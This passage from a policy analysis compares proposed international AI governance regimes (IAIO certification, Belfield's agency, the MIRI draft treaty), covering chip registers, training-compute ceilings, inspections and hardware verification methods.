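ICAO gives scores, IMO follows up its audits with corrective action plans, and the FATF names the worst performers. None of them issues a certificate like the IAIO's. Trager and colleagues would certify only states in full compliance. If AI regulators did as well as aviation authorities, which have had decades of practice, very few states would qualify. The founders could set a lower pass mark. They could also list only failing states, as the FATF does, but states not yet audited could then trade freely.

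### Inspecting developers directly

Belfield's agency would copy the IAEA's three main jobs: setting safety standards, monitoring whether companies and states meet them, and helping spread the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow out of joint work by AI safety institutes and the international AI summits that began in 2023.

The agency would start its monitoring by reviewing paperwork. For example, if a company had promised to reach a certain level of security before developing a more capable model, the agency could compare that promise with what independent testers found. It would later add remote checks on chips, and finally on-site inspections. These inspections might be limited to opening randomly chosen racks of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

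Belfield does not expect inspections soon. The IAEA agreed its model text on inspections only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. Soviet objections to on-site inspection hindered arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. He also thinks US allies are more likely to form the agency without China than with it, so it might never inspect China, one of the two countries that matter most.

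Critics of the nuclear comparison object that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that software is much easier to hide than uranium. Belfield replies that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of electricity. The second reply works for training, but it doesn't help much with a stolen model, which can run on far less hardware than its developer needed to create it.

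The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also put auditors inside companies, but they would come from national institutes and accredited private firms, not from a central inspectorate. In forestry, more than forty organisations certify wood to the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single body accredits those organisations. An international AI body could accredit auditors in the same way without visiting developers itself.

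Belfield places his agency and the IAIO on a spectrum. This is fair, since his agency's findings would also decide whether a state could import advanced chips, and the IAIO could inspect companies on request. The two agencies would still operate quite differently in practice.

| | IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | International AI Agency (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Outsiders examine the regulator, and visit companies only by arrangement with the state | Outsiders monitor companies remotely, then visit data centres |
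| Trade secrets | Stay with the national regulator, apart from what the standards reveal | Remote checks reveal little; testing on site could reveal much more |
| Number to inspect | Every state that wants a certificate | Five to ten companies and their largest data centres |
| Speed | Fast action by a good regulator, slow detection of a bad one | Potentially continuous monitoring, after years of setting up |
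| State passes, developer breaks the rules | The state must notice and respond | The agency may notice for itself |

The row on sovereignty holds only if the IAIO's optional powers stay optional. Trager and colleagues mention that members could make company inspections a condition of trade. They expect this to be controversial because it would extend one country's laws into another, and they warn that it could make an IAIO certificate less valuable.

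Keeping inspectors out of the companies would not protect every secret, because the standards can also reveal information. Suppose a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The IAIO should then lower its threshold for licensing, but someone would have to tell it about the method. Trager and colleagues suggest the precautions that the IAEA adopted when it began to use national intelligence, after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. IAEA staff signed non-disclosure agreements, only a few of them could see the material, and states could brief the director general in private. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining it, although other states would have less reason to agree. Trager and colleagues accept that frontier states will sometimes withhold useful information anyway.

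Auditing states makes sense in aviation partly because airlines, airports and aircraft far outnumber countries, whereas in frontier AI there are far more countries than developers. In the three years to the end of 2024, ICAO completed 36 full safety audits, drawing on a roster of 114 qualified auditors and experts. At that rate, re-auditing the 187 states it has audited would take more than fifteen years. AI audits of countries without frontier developers could be short, but they would reveal little. Small states could also share a regulator. Five eastern Caribbean countries have delegated aviation oversight to one regional authority, and ICAO sends its missions there.

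State audits look more practical if governments also want to oversee firms that run or adapt existing models, because there are many of these firms. Trager and colleagues do want this to some extent. But they would also have the IAIO offer to inspect companies on behalf of weaker states. Its inspectors would then spend their time in countries with little frontier development, while the United States and China, which Trager and colleagues expect to have capable regulators, would inspect their own companies. Direct inspection by the IAIO would be more useful in those two countries.

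A competent national regulator can act on a violation without waiting for an international vote, but discovering that a regulator has stopped acting takes much longer. IMO needed about ten years for its first round of audits, and the FATF's current round, which began in late 2025, will last nearly six. Belfield puts the gap between generations of frontier models at one to two years, so a developer could release several generations between audits. States can also postpone their audits. In 2025, ICAO recorded 20 audit activities and seven postponements. Its procedures now allow it to demand information from states that postpone and, where appropriate, declare a significant safety concern. An AI body would need similar powers, or a state with a failing regulator could keep its certificate by postponing its audits.

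### When the state passes and the developer does not

An audit of a state with a good law and a competent regulator might find nothing wrong even if one of the state's developers skipped a required test. ICAO acknowledges a similar gap between states and airlines. A note in its *Safety Audit Results* warns that a significant safety concern about a state does not necessarily mean that a particular airline has a safety problem. By the same logic, a high score for a state does not mean that all its airlines are safe.

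The European Union has already had a mild case of this problem, when OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident under the AI Act. An auditor checking whether the EU had a reporting rule and an office to receive reports would have found both. To notice the missing report, the auditor would have had to examine OpenAI itself, or check the office's files already knowing about the incident from another source.

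The IAIO's one real penalty, withdrawing a country's certificate, is also badly suited to this situation because it would punish every AI company in the country, and their customers abroad, for what one developer did. Members might do this to a small exporter, but they seem very unlikely to do it to the United States over a skipped test.

In aviation, governments can restrict flights to a single airport rather than a whole country. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from that airport, and it did not need ICAO to fail Egypt as a whole first. Governments could likewise refuse the products of a single AI developer, but they would need evidence about that developer, which the IAIO would not normally collect. Belfield's agency might have that evidence, but his main international penalty, the loss of chip imports, would still fall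 on the whole country. Even a good inspectorate would therefore need the national regulator's help to punish the right company.

### Rules on paper

A government that wants a certificate more than it wants regulation could pass a model law and open an office but enforce nothing. ICAO's figures suggest that this gap between rules and enforcement is common even in a mature system. States seem to find it easier to write rules than to employ people who will enforce them. Among the elements that ICAO's safety audits cover, scores were lowest for resolving safety problems (57.14%), surveillance of the industry (63.07%) and qualified technical staff (63.21%). The average across all elements rose to 69% in 2025, but ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* lists the same three weaknesses.

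Trager and colleagues would address this problem by auditing enforcement and results as well as laws. The older bodies are moving in the same direction. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors before new audit questions took effect in August 2026, partly to help them tell whether people actually use an existing procedure. The FATF's new round also puts more weight on how well a country's system works.

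But an auditor can judge results only if someone can measure them. Aviation accidents can be counted, while money laundering is harder to measure because nobody knows how much goes undetected. The rise in compliance with FATF recommendations is not evidence that laundering fell, and Trager and colleagues concede that the trend is hard to assess. Lagarda and Verastegui give a similar warning about their own findings. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

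In this respect, AI is more like money laundering than aviation. A disaster that a regulator prevented leaves no record, and testers cannot yet establish that a frontier model is safe. For now, an auditor could check whether the regulator reads the risk assessments it receives, whether it visits data centres, and whether it has ever told a developer to stop. The last would probably be the most informative.

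### Politics and the military exemption

A state's rivals may be among those deciding whether it has failed certification. Trager and colleagues rely on the mixed board to address this, and they note that permanent staff independent of the members seem to make international organisations more credible. Reserved seats for the leading AI states would give those states a reason to join, but also more influence over decisions on their own certificates.

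ICAO's record offers only limited reassurance. Its open safety concern about Russia shows that a powerful state can be listed, but Russia had little support among Western governments by then. A finding against the United States or China would be a better test. ICAO audited both in 2024 and neither had an open concern at the end of the year, but their oversight may simply have been adequate. The FATF evidence is more worrying because it suggests that the effects of a mistaken decision would be hard to undo. If AI trade recovered as slowly as bank lending, a state that unfairly lost its certificate would continue to suffer after the IAIO corrected the error.

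The exclusion of military AI is a larger gap. Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as defence or intelligence. They argue for starting with civilian AI because arms control is slow and often fails, and because companies do most of the work on AI. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. They also expect some benefits to extend to military AI, since armies depend on civilian technology and inspectors could try out methods that later military agreements might use.

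Covering only civilian AI is a sensible way to get a first agreement, but whether a system counts as civilian depends on who builds it and why, while its danger depends on what it can do. A government could move its most advanced project into the defence ministry, and the IAIO would have no authority to inspect it. Strict civilian rules might encourage this. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally close this gap, and the MIRI draft could hardly leave it open, since a single secret military project could defeat its purpose. Trager and colleagues suggest exploring an ownership registry for specialised AI chips, which could help with later agreements on military AI, but only if governments also registered the chips in their military data centres.

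## Declaring and monitoring AI chips

The MIRI draft would require each party to find every sizeable set of AI chips on its territory, whether a company, a university or an army owned it. The state would report these chips to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the international staff that would run the agreement from day to day, and inspectors would check how the owners used them. The draft would ban large training runs, and a state couldn't enforce that ban on chips it didn't know about.

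In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. (Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft.) A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so no single site has to be very large. But the chips all come from a handful of factories, and a state can try to track them from there.

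### Which clusters count

The draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one task. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so home computers would not count as a set just because they are online.

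Servers often hold eight H100s, so two servers have exactly 16 chips and are just outside the rule, but a third in the same building would bring them under it. A single NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 newer chips, exceeds the limit, as does every supercomputer. The rule would therefore affect many organisations that have never trained a frontier model, including university departments.

No sharp boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues mostly avoid drawing one. Under their proposal, inspectors would have to monitor any set of chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI, if its total capacity exceeds the limit. The exact definition would go into an annex that nobody has written yet, and it could affect whether scientific computers are monitored.

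### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for any other run above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold so that a prohibited run would be very slow on undeclared chips.

An H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves 50% of the maximum speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic. At 8-bit precision, each chip therefore does about 989 trillion useful operations a second, the same as its maximum at 16-bit precision, and 16 chips do 1.58 × 10¹⁶.

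At 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, 16 undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They call reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 chips only "somewhat impractical"; it would take about two years.

The margin is smaller for models that exist before the agreement starts. The draft limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP, which is meant to stop people from substantially improving the many powerful models that are already public. Sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, but Scher and colleagues do not mention the limit when they justify the 16-chip threshold.

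The calculation would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. To provide the same assurance, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research as well as chips. The CTB could also lower the limit, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which would double all the times above.

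### Registers and declared facilities

Each party must give the CTB a register of its covered clusters within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. The party must update it at least every 90 days.

Before anyone moves these chips, even within one country, the state must give the CTB at least 14 days' notice and the CTB must approve the move. Inspectors may watch the transfer. In an emergency, the state can move the chips first and report afterwards. Broken chips stay under the same rules as working ones until the CTB certifies their destruction. Owners also need permission to salvage or resell parts.

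The draft requires states to bring all covered clusters into declared facilities. Inspectors might, for example, need to be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a state spreads its chips over too many sites, the CTB can tell it to use fewer. States should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, although Scher and colleagues say this may create more problems than it prevents, because many data centres mix the two.

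Chips could remain privately owned. A large data centre could normally stay where it was, in private hands, with monitoring equipment installed. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A university with three eight-chip servers, for example, would lose physical possession of them but could still use them for legal experiments. Governments could make this easier by buying chips or offering cheap electricity at the monitored sites. The US government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation.

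Somebody would have to pay for moving the chips, for security equipment and perhaps for new data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets but do not estimate the total. Their argument that remote access is not a heavy burden seems right for most users, but less convincing for an organisation that bought its own computers to keep its data out of someone else's building.

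Owners could keep sets of 16 or fewer H100-equivalents outside the declared facilities as long as they did not combine them or use them for prohibited training. States would make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales for signs that someone was building a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered a register of every chip but expect few chips outside clusters to remain once states have recorded all the clusters, though no one can check this until the count is finished.

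Concentrating the chips also makes them easier for other countries to disable. This is partly intentional, because it would discourage a breakout, but it means that other countries could use a state's register as a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk under the START I treaty of 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons. But both already had large arsenals, and neither was giving up a growing industry.

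### Following new chips from the factory

Unreported production would soon make even a complete register inaccurate, so the draft's Article VI has the CTB coordinate monitoring of AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. The monitoring also covers high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. A factory that the CTB cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, could also limit total production each year so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave the treaty.

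Monitoring is more feasible for AI chips than for most products. Scher and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that perhaps two or three of its plants can make the type used in most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could also distinguish current AI chips from the phone chips that some of the same factories make, because AI chips have much more memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

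The closest precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile. A chip is much easier to carry out of a factory than a missile, and an inspector can learn much less about what it does by looking at it. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to another annex.

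Scher and colleagues suggest banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that production had stopped, and the world would lose whatever useful work the new chips could have done.

The opportunity to monitor production may not last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that chip manufacturing is already becoming less concentrated, and that the most important monitoring technology may take about as long to develop as the concentration lasts. The obvious example of this decline is China's domestic chip industry, which Scher and colleagues mention as an exception to their account. An agreement that included China could put inspectors in its factories too, but more factories would require more inspectors.

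### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre could still train a forbidden model, so inspectors need some idea of what its chips are doing. Article VII of the MIRI draft provides for continuous on-site checks, mainly to distinguish training from *inference*, which means running an existing model. Most permitted work would be inference, such as answering chatbot users' questions.

The CTB could use human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It could require operators to declare their computing jobs, and it could rerun some of those jobs to check the declarations. It could also require devices on the chips, including a switch that would let the Executive Council turn the chips off remotely.

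Permanent inspection of private businesses has precedents in the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The IAEA operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. But a seal shows whether anyone has opened a container of uranium, while AI inspectors would have to monitor machines that are meant to be in use all day.

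One simple method is to restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 techniques, training required chips to exchange far more data than inference did. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to the outside. The group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a larger training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables but not to any code, which would protect the developer's secrets.

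Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, are less confident in connection limits. They cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. They would therefore use connection limits only together with methods that track total computing. This weakness is a serious problem in the near term because connection limits are among the few methods that need hardly any new technology.

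Scher and Thiergart also describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre's operator records what all its chips have done, offers evidence that the record is correct, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 1.2 days, or about 4% of a month. The operator would therefore have to account for more than 96% of the chips' time each month, or more than 99.6% at a site ten times larger. Checking the record by repeating some jobs would require a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

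If the CTB cannot tell whether the chips are being used for something prohibited, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must check that they stay off. This rule would allow an agreement to start before the monitoring technology was ready. It could also cost states more than any other rule in the draft, since a state might join expecting to keep using its data centres and then have to leave many of them idle until better monitoring was invented.

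Inference is harder to police if some uses of existing models are also dangerous, as when a model might help researchers develop a more capable successor. Inspectors would then have to know what the model was working on, and they could not learn that by measuring network traffic. Scher and colleagues considered this less urgent because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. That judgement is now more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer capabilities advanced.

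### Military sites and commercial secrets

Armies and intelligence agencies have data centres with far more than 16 H100-equivalents, and they will not want foreign inspectors inside them. Article VII lets the CTB vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive the site is. A military site might have more automatic monitoring equipment and fewer foreign inspectors than a commercial one. A data centre that previously trained frontier models would get closer monitoring.

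A government planning a secret AI project would probably put it in a military facility. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors would still have to establish that nothing dangerous was happening there, and that the Executive Council's members would work with the owners to get the information they needed. They also concede that different rules for different sites could make the agreement look unfair. Whether automatic equipment could provide enough assurance in a building that inspectors rarely enter depends on technology that does not exist yet.

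Companies have a similar worry, because checking a declared computing job may mean seeing the developer's code. The draft would limit what inspectors could see and pass on, as the IAEA does with industrial secrets. The IAEA's staff face criminal penalties if they leak such secrets. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's downsides, but they argue that an unrestricted race to superintelligence would be worse. That argument will probably satisfy only governments that share their view of the race.

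### Challenge inspections

Routine visits to declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones, so the draft relies first on the parties' own intelligence services to find them. Each party promises not to interfere with other parties' satellites or other lawful remote monitoring, and not to conceal its activities from that monitoring. People who report hidden chips would be protected from retaliation, and states would offer them and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from speaking. Scher and colleagues think that people working on a secret project may fear it themselves, which would make some of them willing to talk.

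If credible evidence points to a particular site, any party may request a *challenge inspection*. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the host state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The requesting state and the host state must both approve the members of the inspection team. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

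A day is too short to dismantle a large data centre without anyone noticing. The procedure's larger weakness is that the Council decides by consensus. While the United States and China are its only members, either can keep inspectors out of a suspected site on its own territory, and they are the two countries whose compliance matters most. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both run their own verification programmes and giving them everything the CTB learns. A refusal would also look suspicious.

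### What size of facility can be found

How hard chips are to find depends mostly on how many are in one place. The table uses the same assumptions as the calculation for 16 chips. The figures for 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the level where Belfield's rules would begin to apply, extend Scher and colleagues' arithmetic.

| H100s at one site | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding the site |
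|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably findable |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years | Difficult below about this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |

An H100 draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone, so it needs large power lines, which even publicly available satellite images can show. The site also gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that they really are smelters. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, too little to reveal them in satellite images.

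For small clusters, governments would have to rely on owners' reports, sales records, informants and undercover police. These methods work better against private owners than against a state that is hiding its own chips. Sales records also miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would make more than 6,000 sets of 16 chips.

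The draft is inconsistent about how long the search would take. Article V requires states to register every covered cluster within 120 days, but according to an appendix, finding the smallest ones would take until the second year. A state that followed the appendix's schedule could therefore be in breach of the agreement for most of that time.

Some critics think searching for old chips is hardly worth the effort, because new and more powerful chips will soon make up most of the world's computing capacity. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject a voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Both points are sound, and they imply that a search that found 95% of the world's chips might still fail if one determined government held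 the other 5%.

Most chips are in relatively few large facilities, so inspectors could bring the majority under monitoring quickly. The rest are scattered among many small owners, whose clusters would matter only if the agreement set a low enough training limit.

### Belfield's audits and the pause button

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP makes the search much easier, because a site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years for a run of that size. Belfield therefore proposes usage reports and inspections for only the largest data centres. Companies would also notify the government about these facilities and about large computing jobs for foreign customers. Under his proposed agreement on chip exports, each of the most advanced chips would get a unique identity number and a registry entry, followed by custody rules and random audits.

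Belfield's proposal would require less of states because its aim is narrower. It would let a government know about frontier training and supervise it, whereas the MIRI draft would prevent training at a hundredth of that scale. But if algorithms improved enough for a thousand chips to produce a dangerous model, Belfield's inspectors would be checking the wrong sites.

President Biden's since-revoked executive order is the one precedent for reporting the very largest clusters. According to Ansari, it also covered infrastructure providers whose clusters exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and had very fast internal connections. The order showed that such reporting was administratively workable, but it did not last long enough to show whether the reports would be complete.

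Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide "pause button" with which governments could stop large training runs. Under their proposal, manufacturers would report how many powerful chips they made, the chips' specifications and who bought them. Owners would report where the chips went and what they were used for. The MIRI draft would collect much the same information through its register and factory monitoring.

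The larger difference is control over the chips themselves. Under *offline licensing*, a licence would let each chip perform a fixed number of operations, after which the chip would stop or slow down sharply. The owner would then have to ask a national regulator or treaty body for another licence. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the licence could arrive on a physical device. The licensing body could pause AI development just by not issuing new licences.

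Such a system could stop a violation before it happened, which an inspector usually cannot do. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry over a trade dispute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest several possible licensing bodies without settling on one, and choosing one may be harder than the engineering. The remote switch in Article VII poses the same problem, although the Council's consensus rule would at least prevent China or the United States from using it alone.

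### What works now and what needs years

People can already visit a known data centre, count its chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart believe such access can often substitute for technology that is not yet ready. But they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research and development before they can be used.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative, and rates cloud companies' billing records as currently deployable. Power meters are also ready for a rough check of whether a building is doing a lot of computing. But that computing could be climate modelling rather than AI, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for this method.

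Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity has reached 95% accuracy on ten types of model, so it would misjudge about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Nobody was trying to deceive the software in those tests, and Ansari notes that researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who was. A treaty inspector would have to assume that operators are trying to deceive it.

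Treaties would benefit most from chips that securely count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. A stronger design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does. No one yet knows how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its data through this processor.

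| Method | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Now | Needs physical access to a known site |
| Cloud billing records | Now | Miss privately owned computers |
| Power monitoring | Now, for large facilities | Cannot identify the work by itself |
| Recognising training automatically | Now, with honest operators | Untested against deception |
| Limits on chip connections | Under a year of research | Weaker as distributed training improves |
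| Offline licensing through existing chips' firmware | Within a year | Low resistance to tampering |
| Secure counting on the chip | 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more to spread | No working prototype |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such chip-based controls and expected them to take another two to five years. Ansari's review, from April 2026, still classes secure counting as needing research and development. As far as these papers show, the estimates are slipping because few people have seriously started the work, not because it has turned out to be unexpectedly hard.

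The estimates are also not fully independent. Both the MIRI draft and Ansari take their development times from Onni Aarne and colleagues, and Al Ramiah and colleagues drew most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. No agreement has yet used any of these schemes against a state that wanted to cheat.

Ansari argues that governments should accept equipment that can be defeated if tampering leaves evidence, as a broken IAEA seal does, because the other parties could then respond. This goal is more realistic than tamper-proof equipment, but it assumes that inspectors return often enough to find the evidence while there is still time to act. In little more than a day, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run that the draft prohibits.

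This shortage of time is the best argument for destroying AI chips instead of monitoring them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world had no AI chips and no factories for making them, a state might need a decade or more to build what a breakout requires, and other countries would probably see it coming. They decided against destruction because they think governments can monitor the chips well enough, and because destroying them would end AI services that people already use. A government less confident in monitoring could accept the rest of their reasoning and still choose to destroy the chips.

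## Limits on training and research

The proposals set three kinds of rules for data centre inspectors to enforce. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft ban training above a compute ceiling. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets developers train models of any size until AI safety institutes (AISIs) find the risk unacceptable, at which point the state must pause the work. Belfield's licensing scheme, at its strictest, also has no ceiling but requires developers to get permission before each frontier training run.

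The choice between these rules matters most when nobody can tell whether a model will be dangerous, which will be the normal case with present tests. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. Under a standing ban, the company cannot start, however good its arguments are. Under Belfield's scheme, it probably cannot start either, because it must first show that the risks are low. Under the Conditional Treaty, it can start training and continue until an institute makes a finding against it.

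### The two standing bans

Miotti's treaty bans the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, by armies as well as companies. In the regulated band below that threshold, anyone who builds or uses a system must show they follow appropriate safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need. That clause would be hard to apply because the treaty loosely defines human-level AI as matching people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and provides no test for it.

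Read literally, Miotti's ban on possession and use would also outlaw models that people already rely on, because it contains no exception for them. GPT-4 is 20 times over the limit, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025.

The MIRI draft lets people keep using old models and restricts only new training. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues do not think anyone could stop people from running them. The draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one, and it requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP.

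The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Under the draft, the parties will presume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, so a state could not excuse an illegal run by showing that a company only wanted a better chatbot.

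The draft has no explicit rule on whether successive training runs on the same model count together. A developer could fine-tune an old model twenty times, using just under 10²² FLOP each time, and put almost 2 × 10²³ FLOP into it without reporting anything. The draft restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds, which might cover this, but a sentence requiring developers to add up the runs would be simpler.

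### How a run gets approval

Before a training run above 10²² FLOP starts, the state must report it to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they open and safeguards against copying. The CTB can refuse the run solely because its staff did not get enough access. It also approves a set of small changes in advance, which the developer can make without applying again as long as it reports each one.

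Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the training site, and either side can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only methods on the *AI Technique Whitelist*, which the CTB maintains. These methods include the design of the model, the training algorithm and the ways of selecting or generating data. Prompting does not count as a training method, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each approval is also a check on research, because Scher and colleagues would treat a method that nobody had seen before as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

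During the run, the CTB can ask for saved copies of the unfinished model. If the CTB finds worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can halt that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers continuing safe. A state that discovers an undeclared run above the thresholds must stop and report it, and the run may resume only if the CTB agrees.

This procedure is far more demanding than anything Belfield or the EU would require, and it applies to much smaller models. A run of 10²² FLOP is one two-thousandth the size of GPT-4's training run. A research group with 100 H100s would need American and Chinese inspectors on site before starting a job that takes little more than a day, and the draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer. If the wait were long, many groups would probably shrink their experiments to stay below the threshold, which the drafters might welcome.

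The CTB can make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. An exception can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that the CTB will approve smaller runs. Exceptions make the ceiling less rigid, but they require the CTB to judge before training whether a large model will stay within its narrow purpose, a kind of prediction the compute limit was meant to avoid. This should be easier to judge for a model trained only on medical scans than for a general chatbot, since the CTB would see all the data.

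### A fixed ceiling and better algorithms

Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues picked a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they do not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous using the algorithms of mid-2025, and because it leaves some margin for better algorithms. The limit is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, forcing the naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

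The largest models are much further above the limit. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training according to an outside estimate, or 500 times the limit. Such figures are rough because developers publish little about their compute. Newer models may well have used more.

The margin shrinks as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take C₀ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years, so the time needed to fall from C₀ to some smaller amount C is

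*t* = log(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ log 3.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it would take about 4.2 years (2 ÷ log₁₀ 3) to fall by a factor of 100, from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. A developer could then use 16 unmonitored H100s to match the most capable model the agreement allowed at the start, without reporting the run to anyone.

The same formula shows how long the ceiling would keep developers from matching existing models. The last column counts the years from when each model was trained.

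| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the ceiling | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 | 1.5 |
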